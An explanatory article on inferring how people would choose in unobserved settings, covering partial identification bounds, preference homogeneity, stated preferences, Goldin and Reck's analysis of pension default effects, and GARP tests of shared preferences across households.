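# Inferring how a person would choose from one observation: the cost of assuming shared preferences and of relying on stated preferences

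## The problem of one choice per person

Economists, survey researchers and builders of machine-learning systems often try to infer how a person would choose in a situation where nobody has observed their choice. A shop wants to know what its customers would buy at a higher price. A pollster wants to know how respondents would have answered a differently worded question. A company training a language model asks people to pick the better of two answers, and hopes to learn how they would judge answers they haven't seen. Usually the observer has seen each person make a single choice, in a different setting from the one in question.

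A *setting* is all the circumstances in which someone chooses, including the options, their prices, the wording, the default and the surroundings. A *counterfactual choice* is what a person would have chosen in a setting where nobody observed them choose. The economist John List (2025) treats the counterfactual as a problem of missing data in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*. Each person has a potential choice in every setting, and the observer sees at most one of them.

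Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use the word *frame* for a feature of the setting that changes what people choose without changing what they prefer, such as the order of the options on a page or which of them is the default. The season is not a frame for someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, because it changes which of the two they prefer. This distinction requires a definition of preference that does not reduce to choice, so Goldin and Reck define preferences by how far each option furthers the person's own objectives, whatever those are. The observer has to decide in advance which features count as frames, because the recorded choices look the same whether a feature changed people's preferences or only their choices.

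A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a choice with real consequences. *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2020) traces this approach to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. In its simplest form, the approach assumes that people prefer whatever they chose. That assumption fails when the frame changes the choice. If the same person would take A under one default and B under the other, at least one of the two choices does not reflect the person's preference. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports, in words or through a hypothetical choice.

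### Predicting a choice and learning a preference

People often confuse predicting what a person would choose with learning what the person prefers, but an observer can predict choices well without knowing what people prefer. For example, a shop can order stock successfully if it knows that customers buy whatever sits at eye level, but anyone trying to serve those customers needs to know which product they would have preferred.

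Goldin and Reck give an example in which an observer could predict people's choices without error and still misjudge their preferences. People choose between a small payment now and a larger one later, and the experimenter varies which payment is the default. Some take the small payment under both defaults because they give the present more weight than they themselves would endorse. An observer who inferred their preference from these choices would wrongly conclude that they prefer the small payment.

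Research on machine learning has the same division. *Forward models* predict a person's behaviour from their aims, while *inverse models*, as *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes them, infer people's needs and desires from what they do. A common way to build an inverse model is to assume that people choose rationally, apart from random slips, and to infer the goals that would make their choices sensible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that treating systematic departures from rationality as random slips leads to mistaken conclusions about what people want. It proposes inferring biases and false beliefs together with preferences. That requires a model of the biases, and Goldin and Reck object that conclusions about welfare often depend on a choice between behavioural models that are hard to distinguish with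 the available data.

### A worked example

Predicting how a person would choose in another setting is hard even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose an observer offers options A and B to a group in setting 1, and 60% choose A. A second group, drawn at random from the same population, faces the same options in setting 2, and 50% choose A. Nobody belongs to both groups, and both are large enough that sampling error doesn't matter. The average effect of moving everyone from setting 1 to setting 2 would then be to lower the share choosing A by ten percentage points, but the observer can't tell from these shares how many people would change their choice.

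If we know *t*, the percentage of people who would choose A in both settings, we can calculate every other cell of the table from the two observed totals.

| | A in setting 2 | B in setting 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in setting 1 | *t* | 60 − *t* | 60 |
| B in setting 1 | 50 − *t* | *t* − 10 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so *t* must be at least 10 (from the bottom right cell) and at most 50 (from the bottom left). The people who would change their choice are in the top right and bottom left cells, which together hold (60 − *t*) + (50 − *t*), or 110 − 2*t*, people. Their share can be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

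Both extremes are possible. If *t* is 50, half the people always choose A, 40% always choose B, and the remaining 10% move from A to B. If *t* is 10, nobody always chooses B, and 50% move from A to B while 40% move from B to A, so these changes nearly cancel. The observer would record the same 60% and 50% in either case.

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, work through the medical version, where the two settings are treatment and no treatment and the outcome is recovery. If *a* and *b* are the proportions who recover in each setting, the proportion who would recover in both lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). Even a randomized trial of unlimited size would not narrow these limits, known as Fréchet bounds. A quantity is *point identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it exactly, and *partially identified* if such data would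 only confine it to a range. In the example, the ten-point average effect is point identified and the share of people who would switch is partially identified.

The problem is worse for a single person. Someone who chose A in setting 1 has a *t*/60 chance of choosing A in setting 2, which could be anywhere from one in six to five in six. For someone who chose B in setting 1, the chance could be anywhere from zero to one, so the observer has learned nothing about what they would choose in setting 2. Zhang and Richardson reach a similar conclusion about patients. When the recovery rates with and without treatment both lie between 5% and 95%, any interval guaranteed to cover the treatment's effect on 95% of individuals must include benefit, harm and no effect.

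The bounds tighten when nearly everyone in a setting chooses the same option. If 98% chose A in one setting and 97% in the other, at least 95% would choose A in both. When choices are more evenly split, the bounds are often too wide to be useful, according to *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025).

Economists face the same problem with household budget surveys, which commonly interview different households each year. In *Revealed Preferences in a Heterogeneous Population*, Hoderlein and Stoye (2009) asked what fraction of British consumers violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who buys one basket when they could have afforded another should not buy the second when they could afford the first. Detecting a violation requires two purchases by the same consumer, but the surveys record only one, so Hoderlein and Stoye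 could only bound the fraction. Their lower bounds were not significantly above zero, so the data were compatible with a population in which nobody violates the axiom. Even some averages are hard to identify. *Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare* (2018) finds that, with one price and one income per person, average consumer surplus, the money value that buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay, is not generally point identified. Observing choices in more settings does not necessarily help if the people differ each time. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues show that cross-sections with varying budgets still leave the distribution of preferences only partially identified.

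### Filling the gap with other people's choices or the person's own report

To get a single number for *t*, an observer needs more than the two totals. One option is to assume *preference homogeneity*, meaning that different people, or people in the same observed group, have the same preferences. The observer can then use one person's choice in setting 2 to infer what another person would have chosen there.

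People with identical preferences should choose alike, so a 60–40 split is hard to reconcile with homogeneity taken literally. An analyst can keep the assumption by attributing all the disagreement to random variation in each person's choices. Everyone then has a 60% chance of choosing A in setting 1 and, independently, a 50% chance in setting 2, so *t* is 30 and half the population would switch.

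Demand analysts often use a milder version. *Bounding counterfactual demand with unobserved heterogeneity and endogenous expenditures* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2017) describes models with two goods in which consumers at the same rank of the demand distribution have the same preferences, whatever the prices. The household that buys more petrol than 70% of others this year stands in for the household at the same rank last year. In the A-or-B example, assuming that people keep their ranking puts *t* at 50, with only 10% switching. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) calls this assumption comonotonicity and also presents the opposite one, in which people more inclined to an outcome in one setting are less inclined to it in the other. Reversing the ranking gives a *t* of 10, with 90% switching. So the same two totals yield 10%, 50% or 90% depending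 on how the observer matches people across settings, and the totals provide no basis for choosing one match over another. Cherchye and colleagues point out that an analyst who doesn't match people can still find the median quantity bought at each price, but not what any "median consumer" would buy.

Information about groups can narrow the range even if we don't assume that their members are alike. Suppose that half the population is young, and that 90% of the young choose A in setting 1 and 80% in setting 2, compared with 30% and 20% of the old. The overall totals are still 60% and 50%. At least 70% of the young must choose A in both settings, so across the whole population *t* now lies between 35 and 50, and between 10% and 40% would switch. Finer groups may narrow the range further. Assuming homogeneity within groups means assuming that the groups are already fine enough that no differences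 relevant to the choice remain within them.

The observer could instead ask the first group what they would pick in setting 2, which requires no assumption about other people. Suppose that of the 60 in every 100 who chose A, 45 say they would choose A again, and of the 40 who chose B, 15 say they would switch to A. Every person now has two entries, *t* is 45, and 30% say they would switch.

The second group offers a partial check on these reports. In setting 2, 60% reported that they would choose A, but only 50% of the people who actually faced that setting did. This suggests that at least ten in every hundred would act differently from what they reported, though the comparison does not identify which people. The true number may be larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, so some reports could be wrong even if the two percentages matched. Economists call the systematic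 difference between hypothetical and real choices *hypothetical bias*. This kind of comparison can measure it for a group but not for each member.

### Observing the same person again

Observing several choices by the same identified person, or *repeated observation*, fills in the table directly. List illustrates the gain with an experiment in which men and women bargained over the same goods with the same sports-card dealers. Of the six dealers in his illustration, three quoted the woman a higher price than the man, one quoted her a lower price, and two quoted both the same price. If each dealer had met only their first buyer, List would have had three prices for men and three for women. The average gap would have been $1.67 instead of $10, and he could not have counted how many dealers quoted women higher prices.

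List names three conditions the method needs: everyone stays in the study, the passage of time does not change how people would choose, and the first setting does not affect the choice in the second. He thinks the last is usually the hardest to meet. His example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy, who asked people to judge a car seller's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000. Of those who read only the $250 version, 36% called that lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both versions. People who read both could compare the $250 lie with a worse one, so their answers do not show how they would have judged it alone.

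Studies disagree somewhat about how common such carryover is. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six survey experiments and found that measuring the same person twice tended to give the same results as measuring once. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults and found smaller effects under repeated measurement in 16 of 18 cases. For example, Americans support more spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", and that wording effect shrank by a fifth to a third when the same person answered both versions. People may try to stay consistent with their first answer, the first question may remind them of something, or they may guess what the researcher is after. Jordan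 and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the distortion.

That recommendation concerns averages. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that carryover does not bias the estimated average effect if it is equal, on average, in the two orders of presentation. This does not help an observer who wants to infer one person's counterfactual choice, because that person's own carryover remains in their second answer. Statistical tests can also miss carryover. Liu and Zhang added an artificial carryover effect to the 453 usable responses from the earlier welfare experiment, and the standard test failed to detect it even though it was more than two thirds the size of the wording effect. They still endorse repeated designs, and ask researchers to report how much carryover would overturn their conclusions.

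Hiding the repetition helps prevent carryover. The card dealers met hundreds of customers a day and had no reason to connect two of them. Waiting between observations also helps, but preferences may change in the meantime. List describes a study in which the economist Matthias Rodemeier sold carbon offsets to customers of a grocery delivery site and surveyed the same customers ten to eleven months later. In the survey they valued offsets at about 200 euros a tonne, while their purchases had implied 16 euros. Carryover is unlikely after such a long gap, but the customers' views on climate may have changed. Privacy rules also kept Rodemeier from linking each survey answer to a purchase, so he again had only separate totals for the survey and the purchases. When preferences shift between observations, Hoderlein and Stoye's bounds apply even to data that follow the same individuals.

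Even if one person with stable preferences makes many choices that do not affect one another, the observer has only finitely many of them. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, treats each choice from a menu as ruling out some rankings of the options. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings. When a person picks a favourite from all ten, nine tenths of these are ruled out. The remaining 362,880 all put the favourite first, but they include every possible order of the other nine options. A set of menus thus sorts people into types, and two people of the same type may rank the remaining options quite differently.

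When people can be indifferent between options, their choices rule out even less. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, note that a person who did not care which option they got could have produced any record of choices. An observer therefore has to restrict the preferences under consideration before choices are evidence of anything. Even the modest assumption that more of each good is better lets the observer infer choices they have not seen. Under this assumption, someone who picks three apples and three pears over six apples and one pear would also take four apples and four pears over five apples and no pears. Kübler and colleagues prove that if preferences also vary continuously, with no sudden jumps between similar baskets, a finite number of sufficiently varied choices will reveal which of two given baskets a person prefers, unless they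 are indifferent between them. Chambers and colleagues show that the estimated preference approaches the true one as choices accumulate, even if the person makes mistakes, provided they pick the option they prefer more than half the time.

In these theorems, only the options vary and the rest of the setting stays fixed. Without a further assumption, even thousands of a person's choices under one default would not show what that person would pick under another.

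## Pension enrolment under two default rules

Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. New employees have to sign up under an *opt-in* rule, while under an *opt-out* rule the employer enrols everyone who does not decline. Employees have the same options under both rules, but far more join when enrolment is the default, which economists call a *default effect*.

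Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, documented a large default effect at a US health care and insurance firm, which switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in April 1998 without changing the plan's economic terms. Employees could contribute up to 15% of their salary, and the firm matched contributions up to 6% of salary at 50 cents per dollar. Under the new rule, anyone who did nothing contributed 3% of their salary. In Goldin and Reck's reanalysis of the firm's records, 49.1% of employees enrolled under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out.

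The records show each employee's choice only under the rule in force when they joined the firm. If every choice revealed a preference, the first figure would imply that about half of employees want to be in the plan, and the second would imply that the great majority do. Goldin and Reck ask what an observer can still conclude about preferences, adding assumptions one at a time to show what each contributes.

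### The four assumptions

For an employee *i*, let Yᵢ(0) be the choice they would make under opt-in and Yᵢ(1) the choice they would make under opt-out, where 1 means enrolling and 0 means not enrolling. Dᵢ is the rule they actually faced (0 for opt-in, 1 for opt-out), and Pᵢ is the option they prefer. An employee is *consistent* if Yᵢ(0) = Yᵢ(1). The observer sees Dᵢ and one of the two choices, and makes four assumptions:

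- *Frame separability*: Pᵢ does not depend on Dᵢ. The default may change what employees choose, but not what they prefer.
- *Frame exogeneity*: (Yᵢ(0), Yᵢ(1)) ⊥ Dᵢ. The rule an employee faced is statistically independent of how they would choose under either rule.
- *The consistency principle*: if Yᵢ(0) = Yᵢ(1), then both equal Pᵢ. An employee who would make the same choice under both rules prefers the option they choose.
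- *Frame monotonicity*: Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0). Nobody would enrol under opt-in but decline under opt-out.

Frame separability would fail if employees took the default as advice from their employer and changed their minds about saving. Madrian and Shea thought that part of the default's effect came from employees treating it as investment advice. Goldin and Reck reply that employees not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new 3% default, as they might have if they saw it as advice. This is reassuring, though it concerns how much to save more than whether to join.

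Employees hired before and after the switch had similar characteristics, which supports frame exogeneity. Frame monotonicity is harder to check because a direct test requires observing the same person under both rules. A fall in enrolment within any group of employees would have refuted it, but enrolment rose in every combination of pay, age, sex and race that Goldin and Reck could observe. A few people in each group could still have been willing to enrol under the old rule but not the new one.

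### Employees who would choose the same under both rules

The four assumptions are enough to calculate how many employees are consistent and what those employees prefer. An employee who enrolled under opt-in went against the default. Frame monotonicity implies that they would also have enrolled under opt-out, so they are consistent. The consistency principle then implies that they prefer enrolment. Conversely, every consistent employee who prefers enrolment would enrol under opt-in. Frame exogeneity makes the people hired under opt-in representative of all employees. Their enrolment rate, Y(0), is therefore the share of all employees who are consistent and prefer enrolment.

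The same reasoning works for people who declined under opt-out. Their share, 1 − Y(1), is the share of all employees who are consistent and prefer not to enrol. Adding the two groups gives the share who are consistent, Y(0) + 1 − Y(1). Among consistent employees, the share who prefer enrolment is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)).

At this firm, 49.1% of employees enrol under opt-in (Y(0)) and 14.1% stay out under opt-out (1 − Y(1)). So 63.2% are consistent, meaning they make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of these (49.1/63.2) prefer enrolment. The other 36.8% of employees are default-followers, who enrol under opt-out and stay out under opt-in.

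Under frame monotonicity, the share who would enrol under both rules is the highest that the two totals allow. Frame monotonicity also implies that anyone who enrolled under opt-in would have enrolled under opt-out, and that anyone who declined under opt-out would have stayed out under opt-in. For everyone else, the observer has only a probability. Someone who did not enrol under opt-in had a 72% chance of enrolling under opt-out (36.8 out of 50.9), and someone who enrolled under opt-out had a 57% chance of enrolling under opt-in (49.1 out of 85.9).

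Suppose instead that some employees are *frame-defiers*, who enrol only when enrolment is not the default, perhaps because they resent being signed up by their employer. The formula then counts them both among those who enrol under opt-in and among those who decline under opt-out. If *a*% of employees are defiers, consistent employees who prefer enrolment make up (49.1 − *a*)% of all employees, and those who prefer not to enrol make up (14.1 − *a*)%. Subtracting the same number from both groups raises the larger group's share. If *a* is 14.1, its maximum, only 35% of employees are consistent, and all of them prefer enrolment. Without frame monotonicity, then, 77.7% is the lowest possible share of consistent employees who prefer enrolment.

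### Observing the same workers under both rules

German data offer a partial check on this reasoning. In *mini-jobs*, which paid up to €400 a month and later €450, workers can choose whether to contribute about 4% of their pay to the public pension. Until 2013 they had to opt in. In mini-jobs started since then, they are enrolled unless they opt out with a one-page form. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026) found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that average first-month enrolment rose from 6% before the reform to 29% after it. Because many people start several mini-jobs, the pension records show the choices of 10,376 workers under both rules.

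Of these workers, 63% never enrolled, 2% always did, and 17% followed the default every time. The remaining 18% fit none of these patterns. This group would include any frame-defiers, but also people who chose differently in two jobs under the same rule, so 18% is not an estimate of the share of defiers.

Goldin and Reck's formula, applied to the overall enrolment rates of 6% and 29%, implies that 77% of workers are consistent and that 8% of those prefer enrolment. Among the workers whom Bucher-Koenen and colleagues could follow, 65% made the same choice throughout and 3% of those always enrolled. The comparison is rough, because people who start mini-jobs on both sides of the reform may differ from other workers. Still, the formula's answer is closer to one half than the direct count, as it would be if some workers were defiers. People who change their minds between jobs would have the same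 effect, because the formula treats someone who enrols under opt-in as always wanting to enrol, even if they would have declined in their next job.

### From consistent employees to all employees

Whether opt-out suits the US firm's employees depends mainly on the default-followers, because they are the people whose enrolment changes with the rule. Let *q* be the share of default-followers who prefer enrolment. Under the four assumptions, the percentage of all employees who prefer enrolment is

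49.1 + 36.8*q*.

The enrolment data contain no information about *q*, because default-followers take whichever option is the default. If none of them want to enrol, the total share who want to enrol is 49.1%, and if all of them do, it is 85.9%. Averaging the two enrolment rates gives 67.5%, which assumes that exactly half of default-followers want to enrol. Goldin and Reck make the same point about a referendum in which officials randomly vary the wording of the question. Averaging over the wordings moves the result towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a large majority.

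The table shows how Goldin and Reck's estimates change with the assumptions. Every row after the first assumes frame monotonicity.

| Assumption | Consistent employees who prefer enrolment (%) | Other employees who prefer enrolment (%) | All employees who prefer enrolment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame monotonicity | 77.7–100 | 0–100 | 35.0–100 |
| All four assumptions | 77.7 | 0–100 | 49.1–85.9 |
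| Default-followers want enrolment as often as consistent employees | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Default-followers want enrolment no more often than consistent employees | 77.7 | 0–77.7 | 49.1–77.7 |
| The two groups have the same preferences once pay, age, sex and race are equal | 77.7 | 70.9 | 75.0 |
| People follow the default when they have little at stake | 77.7 | 56.1 | 69.2 |

The 35% in the first row is lower than the enrolment rate under either rule. It comes from the extreme case with 14.1% defiers, where only 35% of employees are consistent and everyone else might prefer not to enrol. More generally, Goldin and Reck prove that if there can be defiers, most people may prefer one option even when most choose the other under both defaults.

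To conclude that exactly 77.7% of all employees prefer enrolment, the observer has to assume that default-followers prefer it at the same rate as consistent employees. Goldin and Reck call this assumption *consistency independence*. It is a form of preference homogeneity that applies to groups, so employees within each group can still differ.

The firm's records are evidence against consistency independence. Goldin and Reck divided employees by pay, age, sex and race, and calculated the share of each group that was consistent and the share of those consistent employees who preferred enrolment. On average, when the first share was ten percentage points higher, the second was about eight points higher. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent ones among them were 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment.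 Consistency independence could still hold overall if consistent employees within each group were less likely to prefer enrolment than inconsistent ones, by exactly enough to cancel the pattern between groups, but Goldin and Reck see little reason to expect this.

An observer who trusts only the direction of this pattern can use the fourth row, which leaves a range of almost 29 points. The fifth row goes further by assuming that a default-follower is as likely to want enrolment as a consistent employee of the same pay band, age band, sex and race. This would overstate how many default-followers want to enrol if, for example, people with greater cognitive ability were both more consistent and keener to save than others with the same observed characteristics.

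The last row uses a model in which people go against the default only if they gain enough to justify the effort of deciding. Goldin and Reck assume that the gain from enrolling follows a normal distribution within each demographic group, and that the effort of deciding is the same for everyone in the group. Default-followers are the people whose gain or loss is close to zero. Even in a group where most people want to enrol, those near zero are more evenly split between wanting to enrol and not, so the estimated share of default-followers who want to enrol is only 56.1%.

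If default-followers are assumed to want what everyone else wants, the estimated share of all employees who want to enrol differs by 2.7 points from the matching estimate and by 8.5 points from this model's estimate. Among default-followers alone, the assumption and the model differ by more than 21 points, which matters for choosing a default. If 77.7% of default-followers want to enrol, as the assumption implies, switching from opt-in to opt-out gives about 29 in every 100 employees the option they prefer and takes it away from about 8. If 56.1% want to enrol, as the model estimates, those numbers are about 21 and 16.

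A full comparison would also need to include how much each person gains or loses. Goldin and Reck show that an observer could estimate this from choices made at different prices. The observer would also have to assume that ranking people by willingness to pay gives the same order under both defaults, and that this order matches the strength of their actual preferences.

### Learning about default-followers by making them more consistent

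Researchers can also learn about default-followers by changing how strongly the default affects them without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call a feature of the setting that has this effect a *decision quality instrument*. An experimenter might randomly give some people more time, simpler forms or independent advice, or distract some by having them memorise a ten-digit number.

Goldin and Reck explain the method with a hypothetical internet company that asks customers for permission to use their data. With complicated privacy controls, 40% give permission under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. By the formula above, 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of those (40 out of 75) prefer to share. The company then simplifies the controls for a random half of its customers. In that half, 45% give permission under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, so 95% are consistent and 47% of those prefer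 to share.

Simplifying the controls has made another 20% of customers consistent. Consistent customers who prefer to share rose only from 40% to 45% of the total, so just 5 of those 20, or a quarter, want to share their data. In general, let S₀ and S₁ be the shares who give permission under opt-in with the complicated and the simple controls, and let C₀ and C₁ be the shares who are consistent with each. The proportion of newly consistent customers who prefer to share is then

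(S₁ − S₀) / (C₁ − C₀),

or (45 − 40)/(95 − 75) in this case.

Only 25% of the newly consistent customers prefer to share, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. An observer who assumed that everyone was alike would have missed this difference. The remaining 5% of customers still follow the default, so between 45% and 50% of all customers prefer to share. Under the complicated controls alone, the range was 40% to 65%.

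The method requires that the simpler controls make nobody more susceptible to the default and do not affect whether people want to share their data. The second requirement would fail if, for instance, clearer controls put customers off by showing them what the company does with their data. Goldin and Reck, in their *Online Appendix* (2018), warn that if the instrument makes only a few more people consistent, the estimate becomes imprecise and may be badly biased. They had no such instrument for the pension data, and suggest creating one by randomly offering employees a simpler sign-up process or financial counselling.

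### Using only unconflicted choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that does not require guessing what default-followers prefer. Roughly, one option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. An employee who would enrol under both defaults unambiguously chooses enrolment. The criterion does not rank the two options for a default-follower, who enrols under one default but not under the other.

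The criterion never overrules a person's choice, and Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion with this property can rank more pairs of options. The proposal also differs from Goldin and Reck's because it defines welfare by choice itself, as Bernheim later explained, rather than by an underlying objective that the choice might fail to serve. On that view, someone who follows the default may have no hidden preference to discover.

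Goldin and Reck object that observers usually see each person under only one frame, and so can't tell whose choices conflict. Under their four assumptions, an observer could still apply the criterion to the firm as a whole. It would rank enrolment higher for 49.1% of employees, non-enrolment higher for 14.1%, and neither higher for the remaining 36.8%. Their other objection is that the criterion gives no ranking for people whose enrolment depends on the default, who here are the 36.8%.

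Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, in which the observer sets aside some choices. If the observer knew that everyone chose what was best for them in a particular setting, the observer could rely on the choices made there alone. Goldin and Reck see little reason to think that either opt-in or opt-out is such a setting.

Neither approach detects a mistake a person makes under both rules, such as declining to enrol each time because of a bias towards the present. Goldin and Reck's consistency principle treats this as a preference for staying out, and Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion gives the same ranking because the person's choices never conflict. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the problem. Their method can still recover the choice the person would make without the default effect, but an observer would have to correct that choice for the remaining bias. One way would be to vary both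 the default and the timing of the payoffs, remove the default effect at each timing, and compare the results.

This problem may affect the youngest and lowest-paid employees. In all four groups aged under 30 and earning under $20,000, a majority of the consistent employees appeared to prefer not to enrol. They may have undervalued the future, or they may have expected to leave within two years and lose the firm's contributions, which belonged to employees only after that time. Groups in which more people stayed for two years also had stronger preferences for enrolment, with an R² above 90%. Goldin and Reck take this as a sign that the choices reflected reasonable expectations. The correlation doesn't rule out bias, because people who undervalue the future might also change jobs more often.

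### Who follows defaults

Goldin and Reck consider two explanations of why some people follow defaults. Sensitivity to defaults may be a lasting characteristic of the person, shaped for instance by education. Or people may follow a default when the decision matters too little to them to justify the effort of choosing. If the first explanation is right, watching someone make one decision should help an observer predict whether they will follow the default in another.

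Danish records suggest that this kind of prediction works poorly across different financial decisions. *Are People Systematically Inactive Across Financial Decisions?* (Andersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had reason to change their pension contributions after tax reforms in 2010 and 2012, and also to refinance a mortgage as interest rates fell. About two thirds of those affected by the pension reforms did nothing, and about four fifths of those with a clear reason to refinance did not. But people who were inactive in one decision were hardly more likely than others to be inactive in the other. A shared personal component explained almost none of the variation in inactivity, and at most 3%. It explained about 35% across the two pension reforms, which called for very similar decisions.

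In the Danish study, characteristics such as age, income and education explained less than 5% of the variation in people's failure to respond to an incentive. That failure is not quite the same as following a default set by someone else. But if such characteristics explain similarly little of default-following, matching people on a few demographic characteristics leaves most of its variation unexplained. Goldin and Reck's matching estimate then relies on the assumption that the unexplained part is unrelated to what people want.

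However, Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024), in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, found that employees who chose a *dominated* health plan, one that leaves them worse off than another available plan whatever happens, were also more likely to forgo their employer's pension contributions. Both decisions concern workplace benefits, which may make them more alike than a pension and a mortgage. The two findings also conflict less than they appear to, because a correlation can be reliable across many people and still help little in predicting what any one person will do.

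In the German data, the default effect depended heavily on what a worker had to gain or lose by enrolling. It was 14 points smaller for workers with very low earnings, who have to top up their contributions to a legal minimum if they enrol. It was 9 points larger for workers within a year of a threshold that would entitle them to a pension or to earlier retirement, and these workers were also more likely to enrol under opt-in.

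In Germany the groups with more reason to enrol followed the default more, whereas at the US firm the groups that most wanted to enrol followed it less. We would expect both patterns if the people who follow the default are those closest to indifference. At the US firm most consistent employees want to enrol, so people near indifference are less likely to want to enrol than consistent employees are. In Germany most consistent workers want to stay out, so people near indifference are more likely to want to enrol than consistent workers are. An observer who assumed that the relationship at the US firm also held for German mini-jobs would probably get its direction wrong.

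Effort and stakes explain only part of the default's effect. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues compared what 821 workers said about their own enrolment with the official records, and 24% got it wrong at least once. The default raised enrolment by about 21 percentage points among workers who always knew their status and by about 41 among the rest. Among workers who stayed enrolled under the new rule, the household had nothing left to save at the end of the month in 49% of cases. The share was about the same among all workers starting a mini-job, so workers short of money were no more likely than others to opt out.

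Who follows a default also depends on what the default is. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) reports a Dutch survey experiment in which participants could keep their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default raised the share choosing that option by about as much. But the suspension default most influenced people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default most influenced patient people, people who did not procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people.

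A higher default can reduce the number of people who save. Willingham (2025), in *Automatic Enrollment and Optimal Defaults in a Second-Best Setting*, studied retirement accounts into which some US states enrol workers automatically, with a default contribution rate that rises over time. Participants who faced a higher rate were more likely to opt out and save nothing. Frame monotonicity may be reasonable for a switch from opt-in to a 3% default contribution, but the corresponding assumption fails when the default rate is raised, because the increase moves some people from saving to not saving.

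At one US employer with an unusually high default of 12% of income, only a quarter of employees were still contributing at that rate a year after joining, whereas about half stay at the default in plans with lower defaults. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, point out that 12% was probably a poor choice for employees, because the employer matched only contributions above that level. Those who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than would be predicted from their contribution rate. An employee who would have followed a 3% default may well reject one of 12%, so the figure of 63.2% for consistent employees at Madrian and Shea's firm applies only to the comparison between its opt-in rule and automatic enrolment at 3%.

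## Household purchases and the number of preference types

Goldin and Reck could not check from enrolment records alone whether employees who followed the default have the same preferences as similar colleagues. Household purchases provide better evidence on whether people share preferences. Two households facing different prices sometimes buy things that no single set of preferences could explain, and economists can detect this even if they observe each household only once.

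### When two purchases conflict

Suppose two households each spend £12 on milk and juice. In town 1, milk costs £1 a litre and juice costs £2. In town 2, the prices are reversed. The table shows what each household buys and what its basket would cost in each town.

| | Milk (litres) | Juice (litres) | Cost in town 1 | Cost in town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household in town 1 | 2 | 5 | £12 | £9 |
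| Household in town 2 | 5 | 2 | £9 | £12 |

The household in town 1 could have bought the other basket for £9 and spent the remaining £3 on more milk and juice. It didn't, so it must prefer its own basket, and the household in town 2 must prefer its own for the same reason. The two households can't have the same preferences, because each basket would then have to be better than the other. The same conflict arises between anyone in town 1 who spends £12 and buys more juice than milk, and anyone in town 2 who spends £12 and buys more milk than juice.

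The weak axiom rules out conflicts between two purchases, and the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) also covers longer chains. If one purchase reveals a preference for basket A over B, and another reveals a preference for B over C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C. GARP requires that if purchases reveal a preference for one basket over another, directly or indirectly, then anyone who bought the second would have had to spend at least as much to buy the first. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when a single utility function, a rule that gives each basket a number, could explain all of them.

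Economists usually apply GARP to one consumer's purchases over time. To test whether different consumers could share preferences, they treat everyone's purchases as if one person had made them. A household observed once cannot violate GARP on its own, so if the recorded prices are right and households choose what they prefer, any violation in the combined data means at least two households have different preferences.

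Gross (1995), in *Testing Data for Consistency with Revealed Preference*, measures the size of the conflict by estimating the fraction of spending that consumers would waste if they all had the same utility function. In the milk and juice example, one of the two baskets must be at least as good as the other under that function, so the household with the other basket spent £12 when £9 would have bought something at least as good. Gross's measure rises both when more people have different tastes and when their tastes are further apart.

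### The fewest types that explain the data

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, look for the smallest number of groups that households can be divided into so that the purchases within each group satisfy GARP. They call each group a preference type. They applied the method to 500 Danish households, with one observation of milk purchases per household. No single utility function could explain the purchases of more than about two thirds of the households, but four or five types were enough for all 500.

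The number of types is the smallest compatible with the data, so all 500 households could still have had different preferences. Two households belong to the same type if their purchases do not conflict, which is a much weaker condition than having the same preferences.

The grouping also may not determine what a particular household would buy at other prices. Suppose a third household spends £12 in town 1 on 8 litres of milk and 2 of juice. Its purchase is consistent with each of the other two, so it could belong to either household's type. It would buy at least as much juice as milk in town 2 if it shares the first household's preferences, but it could buy 5 litres of milk and 2 of juice there if it shares the second's.

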